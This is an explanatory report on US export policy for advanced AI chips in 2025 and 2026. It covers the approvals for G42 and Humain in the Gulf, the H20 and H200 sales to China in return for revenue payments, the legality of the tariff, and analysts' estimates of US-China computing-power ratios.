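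The Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorized G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. For Humain, that was less than 6% of its plan:

35,000 ÷ 600,000 ≈ 5.8%

*Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that the approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements." BIS was still discussing those requirements with the companies when Commerce announced the approvals.

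| | Announced plans | Approved | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emirates | 5-gigawatt campus, with 1 gigawatt first | Up to 35,000 GB300s for G42 in November 2025; no license needed for selected buyers from July 2026 | First batch delivered by May 2026, size not published; first 500 megawatts due in 2026 |
| Saudi Arabia | 600,000 Nvidia chips for Humain; 500-megawatt data center with Musk's company xAI | Up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain in November 2025 | Humain and Nvidia planned to start installing about 27,000 chips in the last quarter of 2026, with larger deployments from mid-2027 |

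Humain's latest project is planned to use up to 84 megawatts for about 27,000 chips, or about 3.1 kilowatts per chip. By that rough measure, 1 gigawatt could power about 320,000 chips and the full Abu Dhabi campus about 1.6 million, though the actual number depends on the chips and the cooling. G42's 35,000 chips would use only about a tenth of the first gigawatt.

The Emirati schedule became more ambitious after the agreement. The plan in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025) was for 200 megawatts in 2026, and the embassy later gave a figure of 500. In October 2026 Nvidia said that its plans in the region had not changed despite the conflict with Iran, according to *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict* (Combs, 2026).

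Jensen Huang's departure as head of Nvidia in November 2026 added uncertainty because he had personal relationships with Gulf leaders. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Hancock that he expected Nvidia to honor its contracts but pay more attention to compliance and announce fewer new deals.

### July 2026: chips without licenses

The rule in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) carried out much of the American side of the agreement. From July 10, Emirati government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42 could receive advanced AI chips without a license. So could Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries in the Emirates. Other buyers there still needed a license.

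G42 and Core42 have this status only until April 6, 2027, unless BIS decides otherwise. After that they must apply to keep it, unless they have "become U.S. companies", a condition BIS did not define. For new applicants, the Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications, have no stated role.

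BIS also moved the Emirates into A:5, a country group that gets some of the most favorable treatment under US export rules. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs thought the country an odd fit. Unlike most of the group, it belongs to none of the four main multilateral export control groups, which include the Wassenaar Arrangement. To justify the change, BIS cited the country's status as a Major Defense Partner, which the Biden administration granted in September 2024, and its support for Operation Epic Fury, part of the American conflict with Iran. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also noted the Emirates' growing role in Washington's Iran strategy.

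Moving the Emirates to the new group would normally have ended the license requirement for AI chips sent there. To keep the requirement for unapproved buyers, BIS relied partly on the worldwide requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had promised to rescind.

### G42 under the tiers and under the agreement

The AI Diffusion Rule measured its limits in total processing performance (TPP), so the November approval has to be converted before the two can be compared. Nvidia rates each Blackwell processor in a GB300 system at about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second:

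15,000 × 4 = 60,000

35,000 × 60,000 = 2.1 billion

2.1 billion ÷ 15,800 ≈ 133,000 H100s

This assumes that Commerce was counting single processors. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module with two processors, and if Commerce was counting those modules, the total would be about 266,000.

| | AI Diffusion Rule | Agreement and July 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| National limit for the Emirates | About 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027, or 100,000 if its government signed an arrangement with Washington | No published limit |
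| G42's own limit | Up to 270,000 H100s by the end of 2026, if BIS approved it as a trusted buyer | 133,000 to 266,000 from the November 2025 approval; no numerical limit from July 2026 to April 2027 |
| Large American cloud companies | With worldwide approval, no more than 7% of their AI computing power in the Emirates | No such limit for the eight named companies |

The November 2025 approval was more than twice the basic national cap, even by the lower count. But G42 might have been allowed to buy as much or more under the old rule if BIS had approved it as a trusted buyer. The larger change came in July 2026, when BIS removed the numerical limit. A change of government doesn't directly explain that step, because the same administration was in office throughout, but Trump's officials had made it possible by abandoning the tiers.

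### Market share, investment and Huawei

Supporters of the Gulf sales want other countries to build their AI industries on American technology. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls this "Compute Diplomacy" and describes the November approvals as a precedent for later deals. Mohammed Soliman, a researcher at the institute, has argued that Gulf data centers tied to American companies could reach markets in Africa and South Asia faster than Chinese technology. The Abu Dhabi campus is within 2,000 miles of nearly half the world's population, according to the Commerce Department, so it could serve many of those customers with little delay.

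Biden's officials, however, had already pointed out that China could not yet supply foreign buyers. The Huawei guidance also weakens the argument that a buyer refused American chips would turn to Huawei. G42 depends on American suppliers and would risk losing them if it installed Ascend chips. This threat is less effective against buyers with little American business to lose, and it would weaken if Chinese companies could supply everything a data center needs.

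The Gulf states also have money and energy. Brett McGurk, a former White House official who advises the technology company Cisco, argued that the United States needs partners who can pay for data centers both at home and abroad. A matching investment would help answer the complaint that the deals send computing power overseas, but without published amounts and deadlines, the public cannot check whether it is happening. Washington could still use the April 2027 expiry date to pressure G42 if the investment fell short.

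### Diversion, offshore computing and unequal treatment

Critics worry that China could get the chips or rent them over the internet. In the July rule, BIS acknowledged that the Emirates' trade links could attract smuggling networks, and said it had an export control officer there who worked with local authorities. Approved buyers still cannot supply chips for forbidden uses or to forbidden users.

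G42 is also testing a system that tracks the work running on its chips and lets American partners check who is using them. This could address remote access better than counting chips in a warehouse. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, praised the system in testimony to Congress but called it "a voluntary framework". The system's value depends on whether Americans can verify the records independently, and on whether G42 would lose its access if it stopped sharing them.

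Moving computing power offshore is a separate concern, even if no chips reach China. In July 2025 Warren and Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, asked the administration to restore the parts of the AI Diffusion Rule that discouraged companies from building critical AI infrastructure abroad, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senators Call for Keeping Certain Parts of AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The administration answered that American companies would operate the Gulf data centers and that matching investment would expand capacity at home. American operators can control who logs in, but they depend on the host country for land and electricity. The conflict with Iran also made the physical safety of data centers in the region a more pressing concern.

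Once BIS set aside the tiers, Poland and other second-tier allies no longer faced a cap. In July 2026 they had easier access to chips than the Emirates, where unapproved companies still needed licenses. Treatment was more unequal within the Gulf, where Saudi Arabia received the same initial approval as the Emirates but not the July upgrade, so Humain still needed licenses. Morgan Lewis expected the Emirati rule to become a template for other countries. That would reduce the inequality but also let each new partner ask for the same concessions.

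Another objection concerns MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. In the July rule, BIS promised to "favorably review" license applications involving MGX. It gave no separate reason for singling out the firm and published no standard that would let outsiders infer one. MGX had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with Trump's family, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Warren called for Lutnick to testify about the rule. The investment does not prove that MGX bought favorable treatment, and the firm would have been a natural partner in an Emirati AI program anyway.

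## 2025 to early 2026: chip sales to China in return for payment

In April 2025, the Trump administration required a license for sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip the company had designed for that market. In August, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip there in return for 15% of the revenue. In December, Trump offered China the H200, which is six to seven times as powerful, for 25% of the revenue. Beijing then restricted imports. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, and announced in November that it had stopped shipping them.

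| Date | Decision | Legal tool |
|---|---|---|
| April 9, 2025 | License required for the H20 | Notice to Nvidia, with no published rule |
| July 2025 | Government starts to license the H20 | License decisions |
| August 11, 2025 | Trump confirms a 15% revenue share | None published |
| September 30, 2025 | Entity List restrictions cover companies at least half owned by listed ones | Interim final rule |
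| November 10, 2025 | That extension suspended for a year | Final rule |
| December 8, 2025 | Trump offers the H200 for 25% | Social media post |
| January 13 to 15, 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200, and a 25% tariff | Final rule and presidential proclamation |
| November 9, 2026 | Suspension of the subsidiaries rule prolonged to January 10, 2027 | Final rule |

### The H20 decisions

Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without a license until the US government told the company it needed one. Nvidia told investors that officials had cited the risk that Chinese customers would use the chip in a supercomputer. It expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on unsold stock and purchase commitments.

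In mid-July, Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licenses for the H20, a chip that had not changed since April. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly linked the promise to the agreement on rare earth magnets, which is good evidence that the administration had traded the control away. Lutnick also argued that selling China weaker American chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology.

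On August 11, Trump said he had asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for 20% of the revenue and settled for 15%. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, got the same terms for its MI308 chip. Later that month, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the government had published no regulation requiring the payment, according to Fortune (2025).

The Wire China, a business magazine, interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials about the change. Some thought export controls had become something to bargain with in trade talks. One former official, who served under both Trump and Biden, expected little action on export controls until Trump had finished most of his trade agenda. Others saw no deliberate strategy. The National Security Council had lost much of the staff that used to drive the policy, and Huang could take his case directly to the president. Both explanations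 could be true, because a president who wants a trade deal meets less resistance when few specialists are left to object. But many of the officials spoke anonymously, and some had helped build the controls that Trump was relaxing.

The administration loosened only some export controls. Commerce had nearly stopped approving licenses, leaving tens of thousands of applications waiting. On August 29, BIS issued a rule requiring Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix to get individual licenses to equip their Chinese plants. This mix of actions looks more like a series of separate decisions than a plan to open the Chinese market.

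The H20 agreement earned the US government very little. Nvidia shipped none of the chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended in July, according to Fortune (2025), but Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, said it might sell up to $5 billion worth in the next quarter if geopolitical problems eased. Actual sales were about $50 million, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November earnings call. The government's 15 percent share of that would be $7.5 million. Nvidia blamed geopolitics and stronger Chinese competitors for the shortfall. China's internet regulator had also summoned the company at the end of July over alleged security flaws in the H20, which gave Chinese buyers a reason to hesitate.

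### The truce and the rule on subsidiaries

Before September 2025, a company on the Entity List could often keep buying American goods through a subsidiary that BIS had not listed. A new rule that month extended the restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies. In October, China announced much wider controls on rare earths, and Trump threatened additional tariffs of 100%. He and Xi Jinping agreed on a truce when they met in South Korea on October 30.

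BIS suspended its rule after about six weeks, so an American supplier could have sold to an unlisted subsidiary in September, needed a license in October, and sold without one again in mid-November. China suspended the ban it had announced in December 2024 on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

Both governments extended these suspensions when the year ended. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the American suspension from November 9, 2026, to January 10, 2027. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), China extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American organizations by two months and did the same for separate measures against 11 others. Its suspension of the mineral ban now runs to January 27,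 according to Wang's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

BIS gave no policy reason for the extension. China's commerce ministry said it was carrying out what the two sides had agreed in their eighth round of trade talks, held in New York and Washington in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026). The nearly matching dates are strong evidence of an exchange. Neither side has repealed its measure, so each can bring it back by letting the suspension lapse.

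### Why Trump offered the H200

The truce explains the H200 decision less well. In *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, Phillips-Robins (2025) pointed out that Trump had obtained the truce without offering chips. Phillips-Robins saw little logic in waiting six weeks and then allowing the sales, apparently without getting anything from China in return.

The administration argued that if Nvidia took market share from Chinese chipmakers, those companies would have less revenue and experience with which to improve their products. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in a BIS press release that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem." Huang had also lobbied for months, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The public evidence fits lobbying and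 the market-share argument better than a swap with Beijing, though Trump may also have wanted goodwill before a summit with Xi planned for April 2026.

The market-share argument had an obvious weakness, because China's government had already signaled that customers would have to keep using Huawei products, with foreign chips filling the gaps. Still, there were gaps to fill, since Phillips-Robins put the H200 about 30% ahead of Huawei's best chip and Huawei did not expect to match it until late 2027.

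He also expected the decision to make allies harder to persuade. Washington had asked the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan to give up sales to China for shared security. If it now sold China advanced chips itself, they could reasonably ask why their own companies should keep forgoing sales.

### The January 2026 rule, step by step

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the H200 policy into its regulations in January. An application must meet several conditions to get case-by-case review.

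The exporter starts with the chip. It must stay within the limits on total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth, and it must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the TPP limit of 21,000 just above it. In McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, the new limit is 13 times the power that BIS previously permitted. That figure matches a comparison with 1,600, the lowest TPP at which the 2023 rule could restrict a data-center chip:

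21,000 ÷ 1,600 ≈ 13

Compared with the H20's TPP of 2,368, the new limit is about nine times as high.

The user must also be in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants H200s for a data center in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial. McGuire noted that this protects American cloud companies from Chinese competitors abroad, but also keeps all the chips inside China, where the United States is least able to check on them.

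The exporter must then confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, describe the security of the site, and obtain an account of how the buyer screens its own customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, BIS requires a list of the intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Unless BIS agrees, those users may not share the weights of models they train on the chips with anyone not named in the application. These conditions on remote access are stricter than the old rules.

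They are also hard to enforce. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) calls it unrealistic to expect a company such as Alibaba to screen and report customers against the wishes of the Chinese Communist Party, since Chinese law requires companies to assist the military and security services. Another likely buyer, Tencent, is on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies. BIS can refuse or revoke a license, but it has few ways to prove that a buyer in China has broken its promises. CNAS suggested requiring technology that reports a chip's location, which Nvidia has reportedly developed. This could show that a chip had moved, but not who was using it remotely.

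The exporter must promise not to delay American orders and certify that the sale will not take factory capacity from American customers. TSMC makes the H200 with the same process and packaging as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and TSMC's chief executive had described advanced capacity as "about three times short" of demand. The main suppliers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had sold their output for 2026. McGuire concluded that a faithful reading of the rule would block most or all exports. BIS later approved sales to ten Chinese companies, so it apparently read the condition more loosely, unless Nvidia could fill those orders with chips it had already made.

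The last condition is a test by an American laboratory to confirm that the chips match the license application. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time. Exporters that use it then lose case-by-case review until they find another laboratory.

### How the 50% cap works

The rule also limits how much China can buy. For each chip model, the combined TPP of the chips exported to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the combined TPP of those shipped to customers in the United States for use there. The count starts when the model first went on sale.

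Suppose Nvidia has shipped 1 million H200s to American customers. Each has a TPP of about 15,800:

1,000,000 × 15,800 = 15.8 billion

15.8 billion × 50% = 7.9 billion

7.9 billion ÷ 15,800 = 500,000 H200s

Since the calculation compares a chip with itself, total processing performance (TPP) cancels out, and China can buy up to half as many chips as American customers. If American customers have bought 1 million, China's allowance is 500,000, a third of the combined total. If China has already received 400,000, it can buy only 100,000 more. If American customers buy another 200,000, China's allowance grows by 100,000. Sales of Blackwell chips do not raise the allowance.

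CNAS estimated that Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s worldwide and that 85% had gone to American customers:

2,000,000 × 85% × 50% = 850,000

Adding AMD's chip brought the total to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s. McGuire estimated about 1 million because he assumed all 2 million were American sales. CNAS thought the figure could rise to 2.3 million if BIS approved every older model the rule covers, including the H100. American customers had mostly moved on to newer chips, so the H200 allowance would not grow much. Analysts disagree about how far sales on this scale would narrow the American lead in computing power.

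The cap is a condition for favorable review, and BIS can change it or approve exports above it, as CNAS pointed out. BIS can also approve fewer chips than the cap allows. Early in 2026, officials considered limiting each Chinese company to 75,000 chips, including AMD's, according to a Bloomberg report cited in PC Gamer's *In yet another twist in the US-China chip export fiasco*. For ten approved companies, that would have allowed up to 750,000 chips in total.

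### How the payment became an import tariff

Trump imposed the payment separately from the BIS rule, in a January 14 proclamation under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. That section lets a president adjust imports that threaten national security.

H200s made in Taiwan must pass through the United States to qualify for the more favorable review. When they arrive for testing, the importer pays a tariff of 25% of their value. A shipment of 1,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each would owe $7.5 million:

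1,000 × $30,000 × 25% = $7.5 million

The chips then go to the laboratory and on to China. US customs law usually lets importers reclaim most of the duty on goods they re-export (a refund called drawback). The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* rules this out for the chip tariff, so the government keeps the duty when the chips leave the country.

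The tariff covers very few products. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes two narrow performance ranges that include the H200 and the MI325X. Imports for American data centers, research, repairs, startups and several other domestic uses are exempt. According to the law firm, a company that imports such chips and sells them to a customer in an allied country also has to pay the tariff.

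The payments were unlikely to matter much to the federal budget. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* cites an estimate of $6.5 billion, or about 0.13% of American tax revenue. Raising that much would require $26 billion in taxable imports.

### Is the tariff legal?

In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service examined whether the arrangement was legal under Section 232, the ban on license fees in the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), and the Constitution. It found serious arguments on both sides of each question.

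Section 232 clearly allows some charges on imports. The Supreme Court upheld license fees under it in 1976, and in February 2026, when the court struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under a different law, it noted that Section 232 authorizes duties. The purpose of the chip tariff is harder to justify. A president may use the law "to adjust the imports" of a product, and the Commerce Department's investigation had found that the United States depended too heavily on foreign chipmaking. Taxing chips that enter the country only for a test, on their way to China, does little to reduce that dependence. Trump had also agreed to a payment for chip sales four months before the department finished its report. The government could answer that the tariff encourages domestic production, because Nvidia would avoid it by making the chips in the United States.

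ECRA bars any fee "in connection with" the submission, processing or consideration of an export license application. The government can argue that it is charging an import duty under another statute, and that the duty would not apply to an American-made H200 even if Nvidia needed a license to export it. Critics can reply that "in connection with" is broad enough to cover a charge under another law. The duty came a day after BIS released the licensing rule, and it implements the payment that Trump had announced together with the licenses. No court appears to have interpreted the fee ban.

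The Export Clause of the Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court has read it strictly, striking down taxes on shipping documents and on insurance for exported cargo because they burdened the export itself. It has allowed general taxes that exporters pay along with everyone else. The 25% charge applies when the chips are imported, which helps the government's case. But if nearly all the chips subject to the charge are imported only to be re-exported, a court could treat it as a tax on exports.

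The government could also call the charge a user fee, meaning a payment for a service it provides. The Supreme Court allows such fees only if they roughly match the cost or use of the service, and a fixed percentage of the chips' value does not. The administration does not seem to have made the user-fee argument.

All three disputes depend largely on whether a court would judge the tariff alone or together with the licensing rule. The tariff looks like an ordinary import duty on its own, but combined with the licensing rule it looks like a charge for permission to export. The domestic exemptions and the lack of refunds strengthen that impression. Routing H200s through a laboratory in the United States also creates a legal risk, because the chips then leave from an American state. H20s shipped directly from Taiwan to China would not have done so, and the Export Clause might not have protected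 them.

Courts may never rule on whether the payments are legal, since Nvidia has little reason to sue. Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware in January 2026, citing ECRA's ban on fees, but they asked only for access to its records. Congress could settle the questions about the two statutes by amending them, but it could not authorize a tax that the Export Clause forbids.

### What China let in

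Sales needed Beijing's approval as well as Washington's. In January 2026, Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents that Nvidia's H200 chips could not enter the country, and officials told technology companies to buy them only if necessary. China did not publish a ban, and CNAS thought the ambiguity helped Beijing by preserving its leverage before the planned summit and keeping buyers interested in Huawei's chips. According to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026), David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said that China was "rejecting" the H200.

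In February, Kress said that Washington had approved small amounts, but that Nvidia had earned nothing from them and did not know whether China would let any of the chips in, according to *Washington weighs 75,000 chip cap as H200 saga twists again* (2026). By May, the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told several companies that they could buy limited numbers to train models. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and Beijing wanted companies to favor Chinese processors for running finished models.

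That distinction was central to the American argument. Chinese chips could not yet match the H200 for training, so importing some H200s filled a gap. Chinese chips could already run models, and Beijing was reserving that work for them. Beijing could import the chips that helped its AI developers and keep out those that would have taken customers from its chipmakers.

By early November, about 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters report. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and smaller numbers had entered through intermediaries. Chinese companies clearly wanted more. The price of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had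 also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complied with the export rules, worth over $35 billion at list price.

The size of the Hong Kong stock is uncertain because the figure of 600,000 chips comes from two unnamed people and is hard to match with Nvidia's accounts. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, 600,000 chips would cost $18 billion, but Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales for the quarter to October 25, enough for about 80,000. Nvidia may have recorded the rest in other quarters or not yet counted it as sold, or the estimate may be too high. The $2.4 billion was about 2% of the $108 billion in total revenue Nvidia had forecast for the quarter.

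Forecasters had mostly focused on how many chips Washington would allow. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* treated American license approvals as the main condition for reaching the cap of about 890,000 chips. Phillips-Robins came closer, predicting a slow trickle after a big announcement, as in the Gulf, and mentioning that the Chinese government might cause delays. He also suggested that Commerce could release chips in batches in return for rare earths or other cooperation. But that works only if Beijing wants the chips more than Washington wants to sell them, and by the autumn Beijing was holding up Nvidia's sales.

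Washington had set the terms of the H200 sales with Nvidia, and China had made no public commitment to accept the chips. Under the truce, by contrast, each government had suspended a measure that hurt the other, so both stood to lose if the truce ended, and both renewed it. With the H200, the main American threat was to withhold chips that Beijing was already keeping out. The United States could also collect its 25% only if Nvidia shipped the chips, and Nvidia had little reason to ship them while Beijing kept them out.

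On November 17, Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed H200s and related chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Possible causes include Beijing's restrictions and the change of leadership. The same day, Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

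*Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that Nvidia also left Chinese data-center revenue out of its next forecast. That alone would mean little, because Nvidia had done the same in August and then made $2.4 billion in such sales. In early December, the US government still allowed H200 sales case by case while Congress considered bills to restrict chips more powerful than the H200, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

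## Late 2025 and 2026: how analysts compare the policies

In late 2025 and 2026, analysts debating AI chip sales to China mostly agreed that American chips were better and far more plentiful than Chinese ones. They disagreed about what export policy should achieve. Some wanted the largest possible lead in computing power, while others gave more weight to market share, leverage in a future crisis, or whether allies and customers could trust Washington.

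### Computing power gained in one year

*Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the think tank Institute for Progress, estimates how much AI computing power the United States and China would each gain in 2026. It concerns the B30A, a chip that Nvidia was reportedly designing for China, with half the performance of Nvidia's best chip, the B300, at about half the price. A Chinese company could make up the difference by buying twice as many. The paper estimates that a Chinese training cluster built this way would cost only about 20% more than an equally powerful American one.

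The estimate converts all chips into B300s. It assumes that American companies produce the equivalent of 6.89 million in 2026, mostly in Taiwanese factories, and Chinese companies 167,000. American customers get 75% of the American chips that do not go to China, and partner countries get the rest. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States gains about 31 times as much computing power as China:

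6,890,000 × 75% ÷ 167,000 ≈ 31

| What China gets from American companies | US advantage if they can make extra chips for China | US advantage if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31 | 31 |
| Smuggled chips only, about 4% of production | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| 26% of Nvidia's planned production | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 45% of Nvidia's planned production | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Very large sales by the whole American industry | 1.6 | None: China leads by 1.1 |

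Smuggling alone would cut the advantage by more than half, because Chinese production is so small that even 4% of American production exceeds it.

A simplified formula helps explain these results. It is an illustration, not the think tank's own model. U is the computing power that American customers would gain without exports, C is what Chinese factories produce, E is exports to China, and s is the share of those exports that American customers would otherwise have received:

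ratio = (U − sE) ÷ (C + E)

Let C be 1 and U be 31. If every exported chip comes at an American customer's expense (s = 1), the ratio falls to 4 when exports reach 5.4 times Chinese production:

(31 − 5.4) ÷ (1 + 5.4) = 4

If manufacturers make all the exported chips in addition to those for Americans (s = 0), the ratio falls to 4 when exports reach 6.75 times Chinese production:

31 ÷ (1 + 6.75) = 4

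The two answers are fairly close, so the quantity of exports matters more than whether they cause shortages in the United States. The starting ratio of 31 also depends heavily on the estimate of Chinese production. If Chinese factories made twice as much, the ratio would be 15.5 without exports. With exports of 6.75, it would be about 3.5, not much below the 4 under the original estimate. Forecasts of Huawei's production in 2026 ranged from the equivalent of 62,000 B300s to 160,000.

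Trump decided in November 2025 not to allow sales of the B30A to China, then approved the older H200 the next month. The two generations are hard to compare because the B300 can calculate with 4-bit numbers, while the H200 needs at least 8 bits. The B300's total processing performance (TPP) is about 3.8 times the H200's (60,000 against 15,800), but it is only about 2.5 times as fast in 8-bit calculations, which leading developers used more for training.

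The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) gives two sets of results. If American companies use 8-bit calculations, their advantage is 21 to 1 without exports or smuggling, and unrestricted H200 sales cut it to between 4.0 and 1.3 (1.2 in the paper's summary). If they make full use of 4-bit calculations, it starts at 49 to 1 and falls to between 6.7 and 2.1. The scenarios with unrestricted sales assume that Chinese buyers get 70% as much computing power per dollar as they would from B300s, receive up to $15 billion in subsidies, and still smuggle in some newer chips.

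The scenarios put no limit on exports, but the January 2026 rule did. CNAS's estimate of that limit, the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s, can be converted into B300s by TPP and entered in the same simplified formula:

890,000 × 15,800 ÷ 60,000 ≈ 234,000

234,000 ÷ 167,000 ≈ 1.4

31 ÷ (1 + 1.4) ≈ 13

Even if all those chips arrived in one year, the United States would gain about 13 times as much computing power as China, assuming no smuggling and no shortages for American customers.

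The Institute for Progress expected Beijing's restrictions on American chips to be brief or to narrow, because Chinese factories could not meet demand. But Beijing held up H200 imports for much of 2026. The institute's scenarios are more useful as a warning about unlimited exports than as a forecast of what China would buy.

### One powerful lab or a whole country

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas, compares how many chips each country owns rather than how many it gains in a year. Harithas estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI processors and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one. The estimate counts weak and powerful chips equally and excludes smuggled ones.

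Harithas argued that national chip totals were the wrong measure. He thought the contest was over artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and that China needed only one lab that could compete with the best American ones. The largest American training runs used about 100,000 chips, equal to about 2% of China's stock. Many Chinese chips were much weaker, but China had also bought 790,000 A800s and H800s before the 2023 rule restricted them.

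By this measure, export controls could not stop China from matching American training runs in the near term. They might succeed later, because Harithas expected a single leading model to require millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continued. China could still get around this by spreading training across several data centers or finding methods that need less computing power. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes Chinese developers already adapting with more efficient models and software.

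National totals are still worth counting, because a country with enough chips for one large training run may lack enough for experiments and for serving customers. Phillips-Robins noted that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for research, rather than for training or running its public models.

### Selling in proportion to China's own supply

Some analysts accepted that the administration would sell chips and looked for a safer limit. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposed letting China buy American chips no better than those its own companies made in commercial quantities. It would also limit total sales so that the United States kept about eight or nine times as much computing power as China, compared with between nine and twelve times when the article appeared. Republican congressman John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition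 with China, preferred a minimum ratio of ten to one, with exports stopping whenever the ratio fell below that.

The limit on quality would have ruled out the H200, which outperformed Huawei's best chip. The limit would also rise as Chinese chips improved, so Nvidia could keep competing with Huawei without giving Chinese AI developers the benefit of faster American progress.

The limit on quantity is harder to apply. Suppose officials believe the ratio is 10 to 1 and want to keep it above 8 to 1. If exports cause no shortages in the United States, China could import a quarter as much computing power as it already has:

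10 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 8

But if China had 25% more computing power than officials thought, the ratio would already be 8 to 1 and no exports would be allowed. An error of that size is quite possible. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. Moolenaar wanted intelligence agencies to estimate the ratio once a year, so one mistake could allow or block a year's sales.

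### How soon very powerful AI arrives

Jake Sullivan, who called for the largest possible lead in chips as Biden's national security adviser, later proposed a way to choose policies without relying on one forecast. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) ask whether AI will advance to superintelligence (systems far more capable than people) or level off for a while, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to build the most advanced AI or waiting to copy it. Two possible answers to each of these three questions give eight possible worlds.

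Sullivan and Feldman would tighten export controls "to the limits of enforceability" if superintelligence is achievable, AI is hard to copy and China is racing, because even a small lead could then be decisive. If AI levels off but remains hard to copy and China is racing, they think controls still help, but that Washington should avoid obstructing the spread of American AI elsewhere.

Chip controls are less useful if China can easily copy advanced AI, but how much less depends on why copying is easy. If China has an adequate chip supply of its own, restricting American chips achieves almost nothing. If it is copying stolen models or new algorithms, controls can still buy time. Controls could even backfire if AI progress levels off, copying is easy and China is racing, because the main contest would then be over whose systems other countries adopt.

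The framework assigns no probabilities to the eight worlds, so two officials could use it and reach opposite conclusions. Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to choose the world they think most likely, prepare for the worst ones, and identify which policies they could reverse. Approvals are harder to undo than refusals, which is a reason for caution about sales. But restrictions can also have lasting effects if they lead Chinese companies to build factories and software that remain after Washington eases the restrictions.

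Mark MacCarthy argued in Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) that progress from training ever larger models had stalled and that the leading models had become hard to tell apart. He saw little reason to keep American companies out of the high end of the world's biggest chip market if there was no realistic prospect of superintelligence.

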